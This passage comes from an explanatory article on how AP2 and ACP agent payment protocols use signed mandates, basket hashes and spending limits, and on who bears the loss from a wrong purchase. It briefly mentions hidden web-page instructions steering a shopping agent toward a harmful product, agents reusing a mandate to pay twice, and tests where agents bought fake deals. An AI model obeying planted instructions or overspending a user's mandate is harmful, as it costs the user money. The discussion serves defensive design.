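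When the user is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent assembles a basket with the merchant, and the merchant signs it.
2. Ordinary software, which may not use a language model, shows the user the basket and the payment.
3. The user authenticates, and the software signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed basket.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
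5. The merchant checks that the hash in the checkout mandate matches its latest basket.
6. The payment processor checks that the token is for that basket and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

If the user won't be present for the purchase, they sign "open" mandates in advance. These contain limits instead of a final basket, and a key that only the purchasing agent can use. When the agent finds a basket within the limits, it signs the final, "closed" mandates itself and presents both sets. The following fields from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* matter most for prices and recipients.

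| Record | Who signs it | What it fixes | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | Merchant | In the published example, the items, prices, total and return policy | Not set by AP2 |
| Closed checkout mandate | User, or the agent within the user's limits | Hash of the basket | Optional |
| Closed payment mandate | User, or the agent within the user's limits | Hash of the basket, payee, amount and payment method | Optional |
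| Open checkout mandate | User | Acceptable products, quantities and merchants | Optional, but should be as short as the task allows |
| Open payment mandate | User | Limits such as a price range, a list of payees or a total budget | Optional, but should be as short as the task allows |

In one version of the scheme, the agent's provider gets the user's consent and then signs on their behalf. The signature then shows only that the provider vouches that the user consented.

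If the merchant changes the total, it must sign a new basket, which has a different hash. A mandate for the old basket no longer matches, so the merchant must reject it. If the user is present, they must approve the new basket. If the user is absent, their agent can sign a new closed mandate as long as the total is still within the limits. With a maximum of €587.52, the agent could accept the rise to €489 without asking anyone, but the credential provider would refuse the payment at €495. AP2 also lets a merchant or credential provider bring the user back if it can't confirm that a purchase meets the limits.

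The merchant checks the products and the credential provider checks the price range, so the merchant doesn't need to see the most the user would pay. This reduces the risk that the merchant will charge that amount. But one company may act as both merchant and payment processor, and it could then see both the products and the price range.

An agent could also use an absent user's mandate to pay for two baskets. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. Payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates, but the rules don't require them to. The factory should therefore have ordinary software, rather than the model, control the agent's signing key.

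AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limits of a price range in cents, and its full example correctly writes $200 as 20000, but a shorter example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. A developer who copied the shorter example's format would set limits a hundred times too low, and the opposite mistake would make them a hundred times too high. The fact record's separate unit field helps prevent these errors.

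AP2 records a payee's identifier, name and, optionally, website, but has no field for the payee's bank account. For a card payment, the processor already knows where to send the money. If the factory paid by bank transfer, it would need a separate check that the money was going to the account ending in 4417.

An agent also cannot count on AP2 being available. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the wider shopping process, activates AP2 only if both the business and the shopping platform declare support for it.

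### How OpenAI and Stripe's protocol differs

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, or ACP, thirteen days after AP2. AP2 adds signed mandates to existing ways for agents to communicate, while ACP connects a chat service directly to the merchant's checkout and a Stripe payment token, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online analysis of AP2.

In ACP's first published specification, from September 2025, the merchant keeps the basket in a checkout session. Whenever the agent changes the address, delivery method or items, the merchant returns the updated basket and total. After the user confirms the purchase, the chat service requests a payment token with an allowance that specifies the merchant, checkout session, currency, maximum amount and expiry time.

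The companies can sign the messages they exchange to protect them from tampering. The user doesn't sign the instruction or the basket, so the evidence of what the user agreed to is in the companies' records. Unlike AP2's hash, the allowance can remain valid when the basket changes. A total above the maximum fails, but a change within the maximum doesn't by itself invalidate the token, because the token is tied to the session and not to the exact contents of the basket. If the merchant substituted another valve at the same price, the allowance would still cover it.

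The chat service can reduce this risk by setting the maximum to the exact total the user confirmed, and by comparing the final basket with the one on the user's screen before completing the purchase. ACP identifies its versions by date, so a company has to check which fields the merchant's version supports.

### A correctly signed payment for the wrong item

Suppose the purchasing agent picks the product number of a smaller valve from the next row of the catalogue. The merchant signs a basket containing the smaller valve, the price is below the maximum, and the payee is correct. The manager sees an unfamiliar product number and approves the purchase. Every signature and hash is valid, but the factory gets a valve that doesn't fit.

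Bad choices of this kind seem to be common, at least in tests. Nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37 per cent of 6,156 shopping runs, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did (Manic, 2026, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*). A payment protocol can confirm that a user authorized such a purchase, but not that the deal is real.

According to the AP2 documentation, hidden instructions on a web page could lead an agent to choose a harmful product, but the user's limits cap the damage. How well the limits work depends on where they come from, because the agent drafts the mandate that the user signs. If the agent copies the wrong product number into the list of acceptable items, the merchant will check the basket against that number. The factory should fill in the list from its own engineering records.

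AP2's standard limits cover products, merchants, amounts and dates, but not other facts a purchase may depend on, such as whether a safety certificate is in force. Developers can define new kinds of limit, and AP2 requires a merchant to treat any kind it doesn't recognize as failed. A "certificate in force" limit would therefore be safe, but it would block purchases from every merchant that hadn't added support for it. For now, the factory's runtime has to check the certifier's register itself before it lets the agent sign.

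### Who bears the loss

Whether a payer can recover the money depends mainly on whether the payment counts as authorized. Under the EU's current payment rules, a bank must normally refund a payment that the payer didn't authorize, but a payer who gave an agent permission to buy has probably authorized even a foolish purchase. The payer is then left with a claim against the seller, if the seller misdescribed the goods or accepts returns, or against the agent's provider, if the contract allows one. A bank usually isn't liable for following a wrong account number that the payer supplied, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. It may also have to refund the payer if it failed to do the required name check. Business customers can agree to weaker protection than consumers get. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can show what the user approved and what the merchant offered,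 but its specification doesn't cover how disputes are handled. Courts and payment networks have yet to settle many of these questions for agents, and Bramwell (2026) describes the legal protections as "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back*.
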